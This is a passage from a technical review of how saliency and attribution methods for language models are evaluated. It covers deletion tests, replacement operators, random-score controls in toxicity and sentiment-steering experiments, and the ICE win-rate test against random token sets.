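None of these tables includes random scores, which is a more serious problem because it makes it hard to tell whether 59.95 is good. If the insertion and deletion averages cover the same stages, a random ranking should have a gap of about zero, and most of the older methods are slightly better than chance. But if the deletion average omits the full prompt and the insertion average omits the blank one, a random ranking would also have a positive gap. For example, if the preference were 80% with the full prompt and 50% with the blank one, a random ranking would have a gap of 6 points over five steps, more than any of the older methods achieved. TDD would still be better than chance, but the others could be worse.

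The averages also combine very different results. On prompts such as "The sketch of those trucks", attention rollout had the best insertion result on four of the five models. On prompts such as "Raymond is selling this", its gap was −10.4 points with LLaMA2-7B. The position of the important word probably explains both results. In a decoder-only model, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that rollout moves to that token stays there. Over dozens of layers, rollout therefore tends to favor the start of the prompt. This bias helps when the important word is near the beginning, like "sketch", and hurts when it is at the end, like "this". A method may therefore do well on one dataset because its bias happens to match the grammar of the prompts.

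### Lost evidence or broken text

If the model's preference for "were" falls after we blank "movies", this supports the saliency score only if blanking the word removed information the model was using. The preference may instead fall because the model handles the unfamiliar prompt badly, as with the padding tokens in the first section.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that this problem is worse for models that predict the next token than for models trained to fill in blanks. They measured it with Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on sentences from film reviews. An edited sentence counted as out-of-distribution if the model predicted it less well than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of edited sentences that counted as out-of-distribution, as a range over three saliency methods.

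| Replacement | Off-the-shelf model | Model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Attention to the token set to zero | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Words from another language model | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |

The objection is clearly right for the off-the-shelf model. Almost every sentence with a mask or unknown-word token was more surprising than ordinary text. Blocking attention to the words instead of replacing them did not solve the problem either.

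The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring. This model was trained to classify the reviews, not on sentences with gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute its results to this kind of training, which they say makes a model insensitive to changes in style. But they set the threshold using the probabilities the model itself assigns to ordinary sentences. A model that has lost much of its ability to recognize normal text could fail to flag a broken sentence and still process it badly.

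Soft masking still produces unnatural prompts, although it is meant to reduce the problem. Huang and Chan's version makes one random draw per token to decide whether to blank its whole embedding, so every sampled prompt has the same kind of blanked tokens as in a hard deletion test. Zhao and Shan's version masks individual entries of an embedding. A token with a 30% chance of staying keeps about 30% of its entries, and the result doesn't correspond to any word. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise from the random draws, but the prompts are still unlike the text the model was trained on.

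### Natural replacements, retraining and fixed attention

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a second language model, the editor, to write natural replacements. They trained it to fill gaps in a text so that the text matches a given label, such as "negative". The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor fills the gaps to match the label that the tested model ranked second. If the tested model keeps its original answer, the test masks another 10%, up to 50% in total. A saliency method does well if changing only a few of its top-scoring tokens flips the answer.

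On the film-review sentences, with the fine-tuned Gemma and the smallest editor, the test masked an average of 33.5% of tokens when it used gradient norms and 45.7% when it used integrated gradients. But integrated gradients used only five steps instead of the usual 50 or more, so the higher figure may be due more to the approximation than to the method.

The stronger result is that, for the off-the-shelf model, three different editors ranked the saliency methods similarly, while masking, deletion and the other crude replacements gave rankings that had little in common with the editors'. This is good evidence that broken text affects the outcome of these tests, but weaker evidence that the editors' ranking is correct, because all three editors were trained on the same task in the same way and could share the same bias.

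The test is probably biased because the editor adds evidence as well as removing it. Suppose a review says "The film is wonderful" and a method ranks "is" as the most important word. The editor can write "The film isn't wonderful", and the answer flips. The method gets full credit because "is" is a convenient place to insert a negation, although the word may have contributed nothing to the original answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a related risk, that the editor may have learned shortcuts that the tested model relies on. A neutral replacement avoids adding evidence but may preserve some of the old evidence, as *ICE* (2026) warns about its own fill-in words.

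Another reply to the out-of-distribution objection is to fine-tune the model on partly erased prompts so that blanks become normal input. Zhao and Shan object that the explanation may then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original one. The Galileo prompt shows why this is a serious objection. A model trained on many prompts with missing nouns may learn to get the plural from "two", and "movies" could then matter less than it did in the original model. The objection doesn't apply if people will actually use the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning a large model just for a test is expensive.

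Huang and Chan offer an option that takes less computation, holding the attention weights at their values for the original prompt. Normally, blanking "movies" also changes where the model attends, and might shift its attention to "two". With the weights fixed, each position still receives information from the same positions in the same proportions, and only the content changes. The test then measures the effect of losing the information that "movies" supplied under the original attention weights.

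Fixing attention removes one source of disruption, but the blank embedding still passes through the rest of the network and can produce unfamiliar hidden states. The test also can't measure a token's effect on attention, so it would understate the importance of "movies" if the word matters mainly because it attracts attention to its position. Fixing attention is better for checking an explanation of the original computation, but the ordinary test, which lets attention change, is better for predicting what would happen if someone edited the prompt.

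### What to measure as the prompt falls apart

Damaging a prompt can make the target more likely. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK by zeroing token embeddings in 300 sentences and recording the probability of GPT-2's original prediction. They kept only sentences where that prediction was a word with a probability of at least 10%. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets would have been newlines, punctuation and similar defaults, which become more likely as the context disappears.

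Such targets can reverse the results of a deletion test. Suppose a newline has a probability of 20% after the full prompt and 60% after a blank one. Replacing informative words now raises the newline's probability, so the ranking that replaces those words last gets the best result. This is the right order for a signed score, because the words count as evidence against the newline. But the gradient norm has no sign, so it would rank the same words first because they are influential, and would do badly on the test as a result.

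Chen and colleagues record probabilities rather than logits because, as in the "Newton" example, a raw logit can fall without any change in the prediction. They also found that raw logits were a bad choice of output for saliency methods to explain in GPT-2, whose logits are around −100. When AttnLRP explained the raw logit, it assigned most of the credit to this arbitrary offset and ranked the tokens correctly in only 6% of sentences. When it explained the logit minus the vocabulary's average, with the same model and propagation rules, it ranked them correctly in 99%.

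Changes in probability can also be a poor test when the target is one token out of tens of thousands. Zhao and Shan found that editing the prompt often removed almost all of the target's probability, which left little difference between the drops for important and unimportant tokens. They therefore switched to measuring the distance between whole distributions.

The relative probability that Feng and colleagues use is a sensible compromise for contrasting two words. Like the logit difference, it isn't affected by shifts common to all logits, and it doesn't fall just because probability has moved to other words. But it can be high even when neither word is plausible. If "were" has a probability of 0.0008 after an edit and "was" has 0.0002, the relative preference for "were" is still 80%. Reporting the two words' combined probability as well would reveal such cases.

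### The choice of replacement can pick the winner

Different replacements can favor different saliency methods, even for a simple linear model. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Replacing an input with zero lowers the output by 5 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, so x₁ matters more, and gradient times input gives the same ranking. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to an input changes the output by an average of 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so x₂ matters more, which matches the ranking from the plain gradient. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first test removes an input's whole value and the second shifts it by a random amount.

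*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for linear models. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the replacements are zeros, and plain gradients are among the best when the replacements are uniform noise. The paper also tests more than 15 methods on an image classifier and finds that the deletion ranking changes considerably with the replacement. Someone could therefore choose a replacement that favors a particular method.

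Insertion rankings were more stable in their tests, but the stability came from a flaw in the test. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement content, and 80% of the final score accumulated while the images were still far from normal. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image more familiar to the model. They also found a trade-off among the existing replacements, since those that removed more information produced stranger images.

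This evidence comes from images, where a test can change a small share of the pixels at a time. Replacing one word of a five-word prompt already changes 20% of it, so a short prompt may become unfamiliar to the model sooner. The results at least suggest giving more weight to TDD's deletion scores than to its more prominent insertion scores, though TDD leads on both. Direct evidence from language models includes the disagreement between crude and natural replacements for Gemma and differences of up to 44 percentage points between replacement operators in *ICE*.

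*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends comparing methods only under identical replacements. This prevents one method from getting an easier test than another, but the choice of replacement can still favor one of them. For example, if the test zeroes embeddings, a method that estimates the effect of zeroing an embedding has an advantage. A method's lead is more convincing when it holds across several replacements that remove information in different ways.

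## What happens when the target tokens are swapped or the scores made random?

TDD beat the older methods on grammar prompts, but those tests had no random scores for comparison. Feng and colleagues included random scores in a second set of experiments, where they edited prompts to change what GPT-2 wrote next. They also recomputed TDD's scores with the target and alternative tokens swapped. The edits kept more than half of their effect with either random or swapped scores.

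### Two editing tasks and three controls

The first task is to make the model's output less toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web text, and Feng and colleagues used 1,225 that are known to lead language models to write toxic text. The target is a list of toxic words, and the alternative is every other token in the vocabulary. They treat the 15% of the prompt's tokens with the highest bidirectional TDD scores as likely triggers of toxic text and replace each with a space. GPT-2 then writes up to 20 more tokens, and Perspective API, an online classifier, rates their toxicity from 0 to 1.

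The second task, steering the sentiment of the output, uses 5,000 neutral prompts. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) chose these prompts in *DExperts* because 12 or 13 of GPT-2's 25 continuations of each were positive. To steer toward positive text, the target is a list of negative words and the alternative is a list of positive ones. TDD finds the token that most favors the negative words, and "positive" replaces it. For example, "In the end, that probably means simply" becomes "In the end, that probably means positive". To steer toward negative text, the two lists are swapped and the new word is "negative".

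The controls use the same edit and change only how the tokens are chosen. One swaps the target and alternative tokens before computing TDD's scores, another gives every token a random score, and the third uses the two contrastive gradient methods. The sentiment columns show the share of continuations with the desired sentiment.

| How the edited tokens were chosen | Toxicity | Steering to negative | Steering to positive |
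|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| TDD with target and alternative swapped | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| TDD | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

TDD has the best result in every column. But random scores already do most of the work.

### How much random choice achieves

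A simple way to measure this is to divide the change under random scores by the change under TDD:

share = (random − no edit) / (TDD − no edit)

- For toxicity, this is 0.18 / 0.29, or about 62%.
- For steering to negative, it is 0.33 / 0.39, or about 85%.
- For steering to positive, it is 0.20 / 0.26, or about 77%.

Perspective API also rates five narrower attributes, such as threats and profanity, and random scores achieve 60% to 80% of TDD's reduction on each. If we convert the results in the table to log-odds, which give more weight to changes near 0 and 1, the three shares become 56%, 77% and 73%, so random choice accounts for more than half of the effect on either scale.

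Feng and colleagues conclude that TDD's superior performance "primarily stems" from identifying salient tokens, not from extraneous factors such as the replacement itself. This fairly describes TDD's lead over random scores, because the two conditions differ only in which tokens they edit. The lead is useful, as it lowers toxicity from 0.31 to 0.20. But the conclusion is wrong if it refers to the whole drop from 0.49 to 0.20, or to the whole shift in sentiment.

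The same problem affects the comparison with methods that don't use saliency. The paper reports these results in a separate table from the random scores, which makes the problem easy to miss. A word filter that stops GPT-2 from producing listed toxic words gets a toxicity of 0.36, and two methods that prompt for a less toxic rewrite get 0.47 and 0.41. Blanking random tokens gives lower toxicity than all three. It doesn't beat FFNControl, the strongest method without saliency, which changes parameters inside the model and reaches 0.26.

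In the sentiment task, FFNControl gets 0.82 for negative and 0.68 for positive. Putting the new word in a random place gets 0.81 and 0.72. Random placement uses no saliency scores, so four points of TDD's ten-point lead over FFNControl on positive text can be gained without them.

### What the swap changes

Swapping the target and alternative tokens flips the sign of every TDD score, so it always reverses the ranking. Because this reversal is guaranteed, the swap is a weak test of whether TDD responds to the question it is given. In the Galileo example, TDD would edit "movies", with a score of 0.93, and the swapped version would edit "about", with 0.01.

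The swap therefore tests what happens when we edit the lowest-ranked tokens. The expected effect depends on the prompt. If all the scores are positive, the lowest-ranked tokens are the least relevant, and editing them should do little. If some scores are strongly negative, those tokens count as evidence against toxic words, so blanking them should make the output more toxic. An average over 1,225 prompts mixes these cases.

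Toxicity fell by a third, from 0.49 to 0.33, when the edits blanked the tokens TDD ranked least likely to trigger it. Either TDD's lowest scores mean little, or blanking almost any token makes these prompts less toxic.

The lowest scores probably mean little in this task, because TDD's formulas lack a starting value. If Feng and colleagues applied the formulas as written, the first and last tokens each had a number close to −1 added to their scores, so they would nearly always rank lowest. The swapped version would then blank those two tokens, while the normal version would almost never blank them, even if the last word was a slur.

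The swap also can't test a method whose scores have no sign. Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradient norm gives the same scores when the target tokens are swapped, so it would edit the same tokens and get the same toxicity of 0.24, apart from randomness in text generation. This lack of change wouldn't show that the gradient norm is a bad method, because it found better tokens to blank than gradient times input, whose signs do reverse.

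### Chance hits and ordinary words

Random scores could lower toxicity simply by hitting triggers by luck. The prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* average 11.7 tokens, and Feng and colleagues estimate that theirs contain two or three triggers each. Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens, two of which are triggers. Editing 15% of 12 tokens means editing about two. The chance that two random picks miss both triggers is 10/12 × 9/11, so the chance of hitting at least one is

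1 − (10/12 × 9/11) = 42/132, or about 32%.

With three triggers, it is about 45%.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. Suppose that blanking one trigger gives the full benefit, blanking any other word gives none, and TDD always blanks a trigger. Random choice should then achieve 32% of TDD's reduction with two triggers per prompt, or 45% with three, but it achieved 62%. For luck alone to produce 62% with two triggers, TDD would have to miss both in about half of the prompts. The swapped version would also have to blank a trigger in 28% of prompts, nearly as often as random choice would, even though it chooses the tokens that TDD ranks last.

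A simpler explanation is that blanking ordinary words also reduces toxicity. If blanking any two ordinary words lowers toxicity to 0.33, as in the swapped version, and blanking the two triggers instead lowers it by a further 0.13, to TDD's 0.20, then random choice should give a score between the two. Two random picks remove one sixth of the triggers on average, so the expected score is 0.33 − 0.13/6, or about 0.31. The random version did score 0.31, but the gap between 0.33 and 0.31 is too small to confirm the explanation. If it is right, a little over half of TDD's reduction comes from disturbing the prompt and the rest from finding triggers.

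This is plausible because the prompts were chosen for the test because their exact wording leads to toxic text, so almost any change to the wording could weaken the effect. The blanks don't seem to reduce toxicity by turning the output into nonsense. The output's perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, was 23.34 with random blanks and 23.06 with no edit.

Two more controls would help settle the question. Blanking random words that aren't triggers would measure the effect of disturbing the prompt. Blanking every word in the prompt that appears on the toxic word list would show whether saliency scores are needed. In the paper's illustration, the trigger is an obvious profanity that any such list would catch. The paper's word filter doesn't test whether the scores are needed, because it blocks toxic words only in the output.

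### The sentiment results as a crossover

The swap is more useful in the sentiment task, because the two directions of steering already exchange the target and the alternative. Normal steering to positive replaces the token that TDD scores as most negative in the prompt, and the swapped version replaces the one it scores as most positive. Steering to negative normally replaces the most positive token, and the swapped version replaces the most negative. We can therefore rearrange the results by which token was replaced and which word took its place. Each entry is the percentage of positive continuations, counting every continuation that isn't negative as positive.

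| Token replaced | New word is "positive" | New word is "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| The most negative, according to TDD | 78% (normal) | 20% (swapped) |
| The most positive, according to TDD | 71% (swapped) | 13% (normal) |
| Random | 72% | 19% |

Changing the inserted word moves the result by 53 to 58 points, while changing which token it replaces moves it by at most seven. Most of the steering therefore comes from the inserted word. The tests lack a useful control, which would be to insert "positive" or "negative" without removing anything.

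The seven points show that TDD can distinguish the two kinds of token, because position alone can't easily explain the results in both columns. Without the crossover, it could. In the paper's example, TDD replaces the last token, so the continuation starts right after the word "positive", which may be the most effective place for it. A method that often picks the last token would then do well even if its scores didn't reflect sentiment. But if the most negative tokens were usually in better positions, replacing them should also work better when the new word is "negative", and it works worse.

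The table also helps explain why the swapped version does only one point worse than random scores in each direction. When the edit replaces a positive word with "positive", the prompt still contains a positive word, whereas replacing a negative word also removes evidence that would compete with the new word. So the small gap doesn't mean TDD's lowest scores were meaningless here.

The gradient norm has no sign, so it replaces the same token whether the goal is positive or negative text. It produced 70% positive text with the new word "positive" and 16% with "negative", both lower than with random choice. The tokens it picked must therefore have leaned toward positive text on average. Replacing them helped when steering to negative, where the gradient norm scored 0.84 against 0.81 for random choice, and hurt when steering to positive, where it was the only saliency method to score below random.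 The gradient norm was finding influential words of either kind, although the negative column alone would make it look good at finding positive words.

### How much of this could be noise

Feng and colleagues report no error bars or repeated random draws, but the sampling error can be estimated roughly. If each of the 5,000 sentiment prompts has one continuation, the difference between two methods has a standard error of a little under one percentage point. TDD's six-point lead over random scores is about seven times that, which is too large to be luck. The one-point gap between the swapped version and random scores could easily be chance.

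Toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, so with 1,225 prompts the standard error of a difference is at most about 0.02. TDD's lead of 0.11 over random scores is again well beyond chance, but the difference of 0.02 between random scores and the swapped version is not. Repeating the random draws would probably change little if each prompt had its own random scores, since the average already covers thousands of draws.

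Feng and colleagues also asked three people to rate 300 outputs from 1 to 5, which is a useful check because a classifier could favor one method for the wrong reasons. TDD came first on all three tasks. For toxicity, it averaged 3.76, FFNControl 3.69, gradient times input 3.64 and the gradient norm 3.57. Perspective API had ranked the gradient norm above both FFNControl and gradient times input, so the two rankings differ below first place. The people didn't rate any outputs from random scores, so their ratings can't show how much of TDD's success comes from its choice of tokens.

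### The same tasks on a newer model

Zhang and colleagues repeated both tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger and newer model than GPT-2, to test their method ABO. They compared it with TDD, TokenSHAP and AT2.

| How the edited tokens were chosen | Toxicity | Steering to negative | Steering to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.53 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| TDD | 0.36 | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 80.2% | 68.3% |
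| AT2 | 0.28 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| ABO | 0.24 | 89.7% | 81.5% |

ABO has the best result in every column of the table, by a wide margin on sentiment. But the table has no row for random scores, although the GPT-2 experiments had shown how much that comparison matters. Zhang and colleagues use a baseline that gives every token the same score, but only in their tests with hidden messages and shortened prompts.

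The GPT-2 results suggest what the missing row might contain. Random blanks cut GPT-2's toxicity by 37%. The same percentage cut would lower Mistral's toxicity from 0.53 to about 0.34, which is better than TDD and TokenSHAP. Placing the new word at random shifted GPT-2's sentiment by 33 points toward negative and 20 toward positive. The same shifts would give Mistral 86.6% and 66.4%, beating every method except ABO on negative text and roughly matching AT2 on positive text. These numbers aren't predictions, because Mistral may well react differently to edits. But three of the four methods could be no better than chance in at least one column, and the published results wouldn't show it.

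AT2's success is another reason for doubt. Its formula doesn't include the target, so if the attention comes from the end of the prompt, its scores are the same whether the targets are toxic words or any other words. AT2 still lowered toxicity to 0.28, while TDD, which uses the list of toxic words, only reached 0.36. Finding words that matter for any reason may be enough to do well on this task.

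Other details make the numbers hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of tokens they blanked in the toxicity task, and a method that blanks more tokens should reduce toxicity further. TDD scores lower than TokenSHAP on overall toxicity (0.36 versus 0.41), but TokenSHAP scores lower on all five narrower attributes. The results are averages over three runs, without error bars, so readers can't tell whether this reversal is noise.

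Comparing toxicity scores between the two papers is also risky. *Whispering Experts* (2024) used a different classifier for its toxicity tests because the model behind Perspective API can change without notice. The random row from the GPT-2 paper therefore can't replace one on Mistral, even if the two models behaved alike. Producing the missing row would have required one more continuation for each of the 1,225 toxic prompts and two more for each of the 5,000 neutral ones, without computing any saliency scores.

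## How often do saliency methods beat randomly chosen tokens?

The Mistral experiments with ABO did not include random scores, but two other 2026 papers compared saliency methods with random choice across several models and tasks. In both, popular methods often did no better than chance. How often they beat chance depends on the test and the kind of random control.

### What each control holds fixed

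| Control | What it replaces | What stays the same | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | The method's scores | The prompt, the edit and the number of tokens edited | Any tokens would have done as well |
| Shuffled scores | Which token gets which score | All of the above, plus the exact set of scores | The size or spread of the scores caused the result |
| Size-matched random sets | The selected tokens | The number of tokens selected | Any selection of that size would have done as well |
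| Sets matched for position or word type | The selected tokens | Their number, and their positions or word types | The method just prefers certain positions or kinds of word |
| Uniform baseline | The method's scores | The prompt and the edit | Treating all tokens alike would have done as well |
| Random model weights | What the model learned | The prompt, the architecture and the saliency formula | The scores don't depend on the trained weights |

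Feng and colleagues used random scores as a control for TDD. If a test uses only the ranking, random scores are equivalent to shuffled scores, since both put the tokens in a random order. They differ when the scores set the probability of masking each token. Suppose a method gives one token a score of 0.9 and nine others 0.01 each. The original and shuffled scores both mask about one token on average, but random scores between 0 and 1 mask about five. A difference in results between the method and random scores could then come from the number of tokens masked.

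The uniform baseline works with soft masking, but it gives every token the same score, so its result in a ranking test depends on how the software breaks ties. If the software takes tied tokens in order, the test edits the beginning of the prompt.

### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the random-weight control to test explanations of image classifiers. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. If the maps barely change in either test, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

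Plain gradients changed a lot when the network had random weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same maps as before, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure of similarity. The correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the absolute sizes of the scores still correlated with the originals. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids one common similarity measure for this reason, citing a 2023 finding that such measures can stay misleadingly high because the input's structure survives.

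The results for images don't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, randomized a BERT model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The median similarity between the integrated-gradients scores before and after randomization was close to zero. They attribute the difference from images to how integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. In an image, this distance contains the outlines of objects, but in text the method adds up the products over a token's whole embedding, where positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

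*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports less reassuring results. It compares the 25% of tokens ranked most salient for a trained model with those for a second trained model and for an "untrained" one. The table gives the shared tokens as a percentage of all tokens in either selection, averaged over 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two random selections would score about 14%.

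| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 65% | 29% |

The "untrained" model kept the trained model's encoder, which processes the text, and had random weights only in the layers after it. The plain gradient's apparent failure therefore shows that its rankings depend little on those last layers, not that they ignore what the model learned. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) randomized the same layers and got overlaps of only 12% to 28%, with attention scaled by gradients and a different training method.

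Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens in order of saliency until the prediction changed. With BERT on film-review sentences, they had to replace 22% of the tokens when ordering them by KernelSHAP, 38% by integrated gradients, 50% by plain gradients and 61% by random scores. All four saliency methods beat random scores in all 16 combinations. But the methods also beat random scores on the "untrained" models, which Zafar and colleagues count as a failure.

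A faithful saliency method should beat randomly chosen tokens even on a network with random weights, because such a network still computes its output from the text. Beating random tokens shows that the scores follow the network's behavior, whether or not training produced it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a related problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into simpler features. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, standard quality scores for these features were often similar for trained and random weights. The features from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, and the quality scores did not penalize this.

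*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the weight test necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the model's weights to seed a random-number generator would pass, since any change to the weights would produce new scores. A rule that gave nouns and adjectives high scores would fail because it doesn't use the model, but it could easily beat random tokens on a sentiment task. The weight test and the random-token comparison therefore catch different errors, and a good method should pass both.

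### The ICE test

*ICE* compares a saliency method with size-matched random sets, using these steps for each text:

1. Take the 20% of tokens with the highest scores as the rationale.
2. Keep the rationale, delete or replace every other token, and measure the model's score for its original prediction.
3. Calculate the normalized score retention (NSR), the share of the original signal that survives.
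4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 50 random sets of the same size.
5. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random sets with a lower NSR than the rationale.

The formula for retention is

NSR = [s(rationale kept) − s(empty)] / [s(full text) − s(empty)]

where s is the prediction score and "empty" means the instructions without any text to classify.

The paper's example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty input scores 0.50. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone score 0.72, so

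NSR = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

The rationale beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. The p-value counts the sets that did at least as well and adds one to both numbers:

p = (1 + 4) / (50 + 1) = 5/51, or about 0.098

ICE also reports an effect size, calculated by subtracting the random sets' average NSR from the rationale's NSR and dividing the difference by the random sets' standard deviation. If the rationale's NSR is 0.79 and the random sets average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size would be (0.79 − 0.45) / 0.20 = 1.7.

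The paper describes the 92% win rate as strong faithfulness, although a p-value of 0.098 is weak statistical evidence. The mismatch comes from the short text. If each word is one token, there are only ten possible pairs of words, including the rationale itself. About five of the 50 random draws should pick the rationale, and ICE counts these ties as losses, so 92% is about the win rate the best possible pair would get. The example also keeps 40% of the words instead of the usual 20%.

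On longer texts, the number of random sets limits how low p can go. With 50 sets, the minimum is 1/51, or about 0.02. ICE uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to adjust for testing many texts, which controls the share of false positives among the significant results. For 500 texts at the paper's threshold of 0.10, the i-th smallest p-value has to be at most 0.10 · i / 500. Since no p-value is below 1/51, no text can count as significant unless at least 99 texts do.

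A similar limit may explain an odd pattern in the paper's BERT results, which are based on 100 random sets. With that many sets, no text can count as significant unless at least 10% of the texts do. Of the 20 combinations of method and dataset, 17 have a significance rate of exactly 0%, and the others have 11%, 33% and 57%. The zeros could be due to using too few random sets rather than to explanations that were no better than chance.

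### Win rates on seven language models

The main experiment used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 texts from each of four English datasets. Two contain film reviews, short and long. The others are AG News, where the model has to name the topic of a news story, and e-SNLI, where it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The saliency methods were attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers, and gradients. With deletion, the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had these average win rates:

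| Win rate | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 4 | 14 |
| 50–60% | 8 | 7 |
| Above 60% | 16 | 7 |

In 18 of the 56 combinations, the rationale lost to random tokens more often than it won. Fourteen of these used gradients. In one of the paper's examples, the gradient method selects "a" but not "gorgeous", "witty" or "seductive", which gives a win rate of 0%.

Gradients also had the highest win rate, 97.2%, with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, but only 29.5% with GPT-2 on the same dataset. The wording of the instructions matters too. In a separate test of GPT-2 on e-SNLI, gradients had a win rate of 14.7% with the standard prompt and 68.6% with one that asked for true, false or unclear. GPT-2 was right about a third of the time with either prompt, no better than guessing among three answers. A saliency method can be faithful even when the model is guessing, but these results provide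 little evidence about models that can do the task.

The paper tested a second replacement operator, retrieval infill, on the same rationales. It replaces the tokens outside the rationale with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that indicate a label. In the film example, it lowers the NSR to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

Switching the operator from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence. The biggest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention fell from 86.4% to 42.6% while gradients barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention was therefore slightly ahead of gradients with deletion but about 41 points behind with infill.

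Comparing against random sets doesn't cancel out the effect of the operator, even though the random sets undergo the same edit. In a smaller test of GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% when an unknown-word token replaced the other words. The paper attributes this to degenerate outputs. If the model gives nearly the same output for every masked text, many comparisons could be ties, which lower the win rate.

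### Cut-offs and unmatched sets

ICE calls a win rate below 50% anti-faithful, 50–55% near-random, 55–60% weakly faithful and above 60% faithful. These cut-offs are generous, since a "faithful" method can lose to or tie with random tokens almost 40% of the time. The paper also applies them inconsistently, labelling the 68% in the film example "weakly faithful".

The number of changed verdicts also depends on the cut-off. In the published attention results, infill changes 3 of the 28 verdicts at a cut-off of 50%, 5 at 55% and 6 at 60%. Only Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI changes verdict at all three cut-offs. Gaps like the one for Llama 3.2 make the finding that the operator matters solid, but the figure of 18% (5 of 28) depends partly on the cut-off.

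The same caution applies to the 18 anti-faithful results. Nine of them lie between 45% and 50%, and the 95% confidence intervals the paper gives for other results mostly extend three to five points in each direction, so several of the nine could be due to chance. An average near 50% also doesn't rule out large effects, since a method that always beat random tokens on half the texts and always lost on the other half would average 50%.

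Keeping 20% of the tokens is another arbitrary choice. On German reviews, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 47.2% when the test kept 10% of the tokens and 66.6% when it kept half. On French reviews with 20% of the tokens kept, the same test gives GPT-2's attention a win rate of 49.0%, but the paper's main table gives 15.8%. Some other difference between the two runs must have a large effect, or one of the numbers is wrong.

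The random sets match the rationale only in size, so a method can have a high win rate just because it favors some kinds of words. Attention might beat random tokens on a sentiment task by picking adjectives, without identifying which adjectives the model relied on. Matching the random sets for word type would test this. In the film example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" would then be compared only with the other adjective pairs, "gorgeous" and "witty" or "witty" and "seductive". Matching for position would show whether gradients do badly because they favor the start of a sentence.

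Keeping whole phrases can also skew the comparison. If the random sets keep scattered words, the method's choice gives the model more natural text. Random sets made of phrases of the same lengths would control for this, but such strict matching leaves few possible sets in a short text, as the three pairs of adjectives show.

### Human rationales and raw scores

*ICE* also tested whether the explanations that beat random tokens are the ones that agree with people. In e-SNLI, people marked the words that justify each answer. For three models, the correlation between an explanation's overlap with these words and its win rate against random tokens was between −0.02 and 0.03. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a weaker one could exist. Even so, agreement with people was of no practical use for predicting which explanations would beat random tokens.

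Another comparison, covering ten models and six tasks, shows what a random control adds to ERASER's raw measures. It tests sentences of a model's written reasoning instead of prompt tokens. The paper counted an ERASER score as positive above 0.5 and a win rate as positive above 55%. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER's was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one question-answering task, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the win rate was 19% because removing random sentences usually did even more damage.

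The 0.5 cut-off is the paper's own choice, so the exact number of disagreements means little. No other fixed cut-off would solve the problem either, because the score from random removal varies with the model and the task.

### When methods keep different amounts of text

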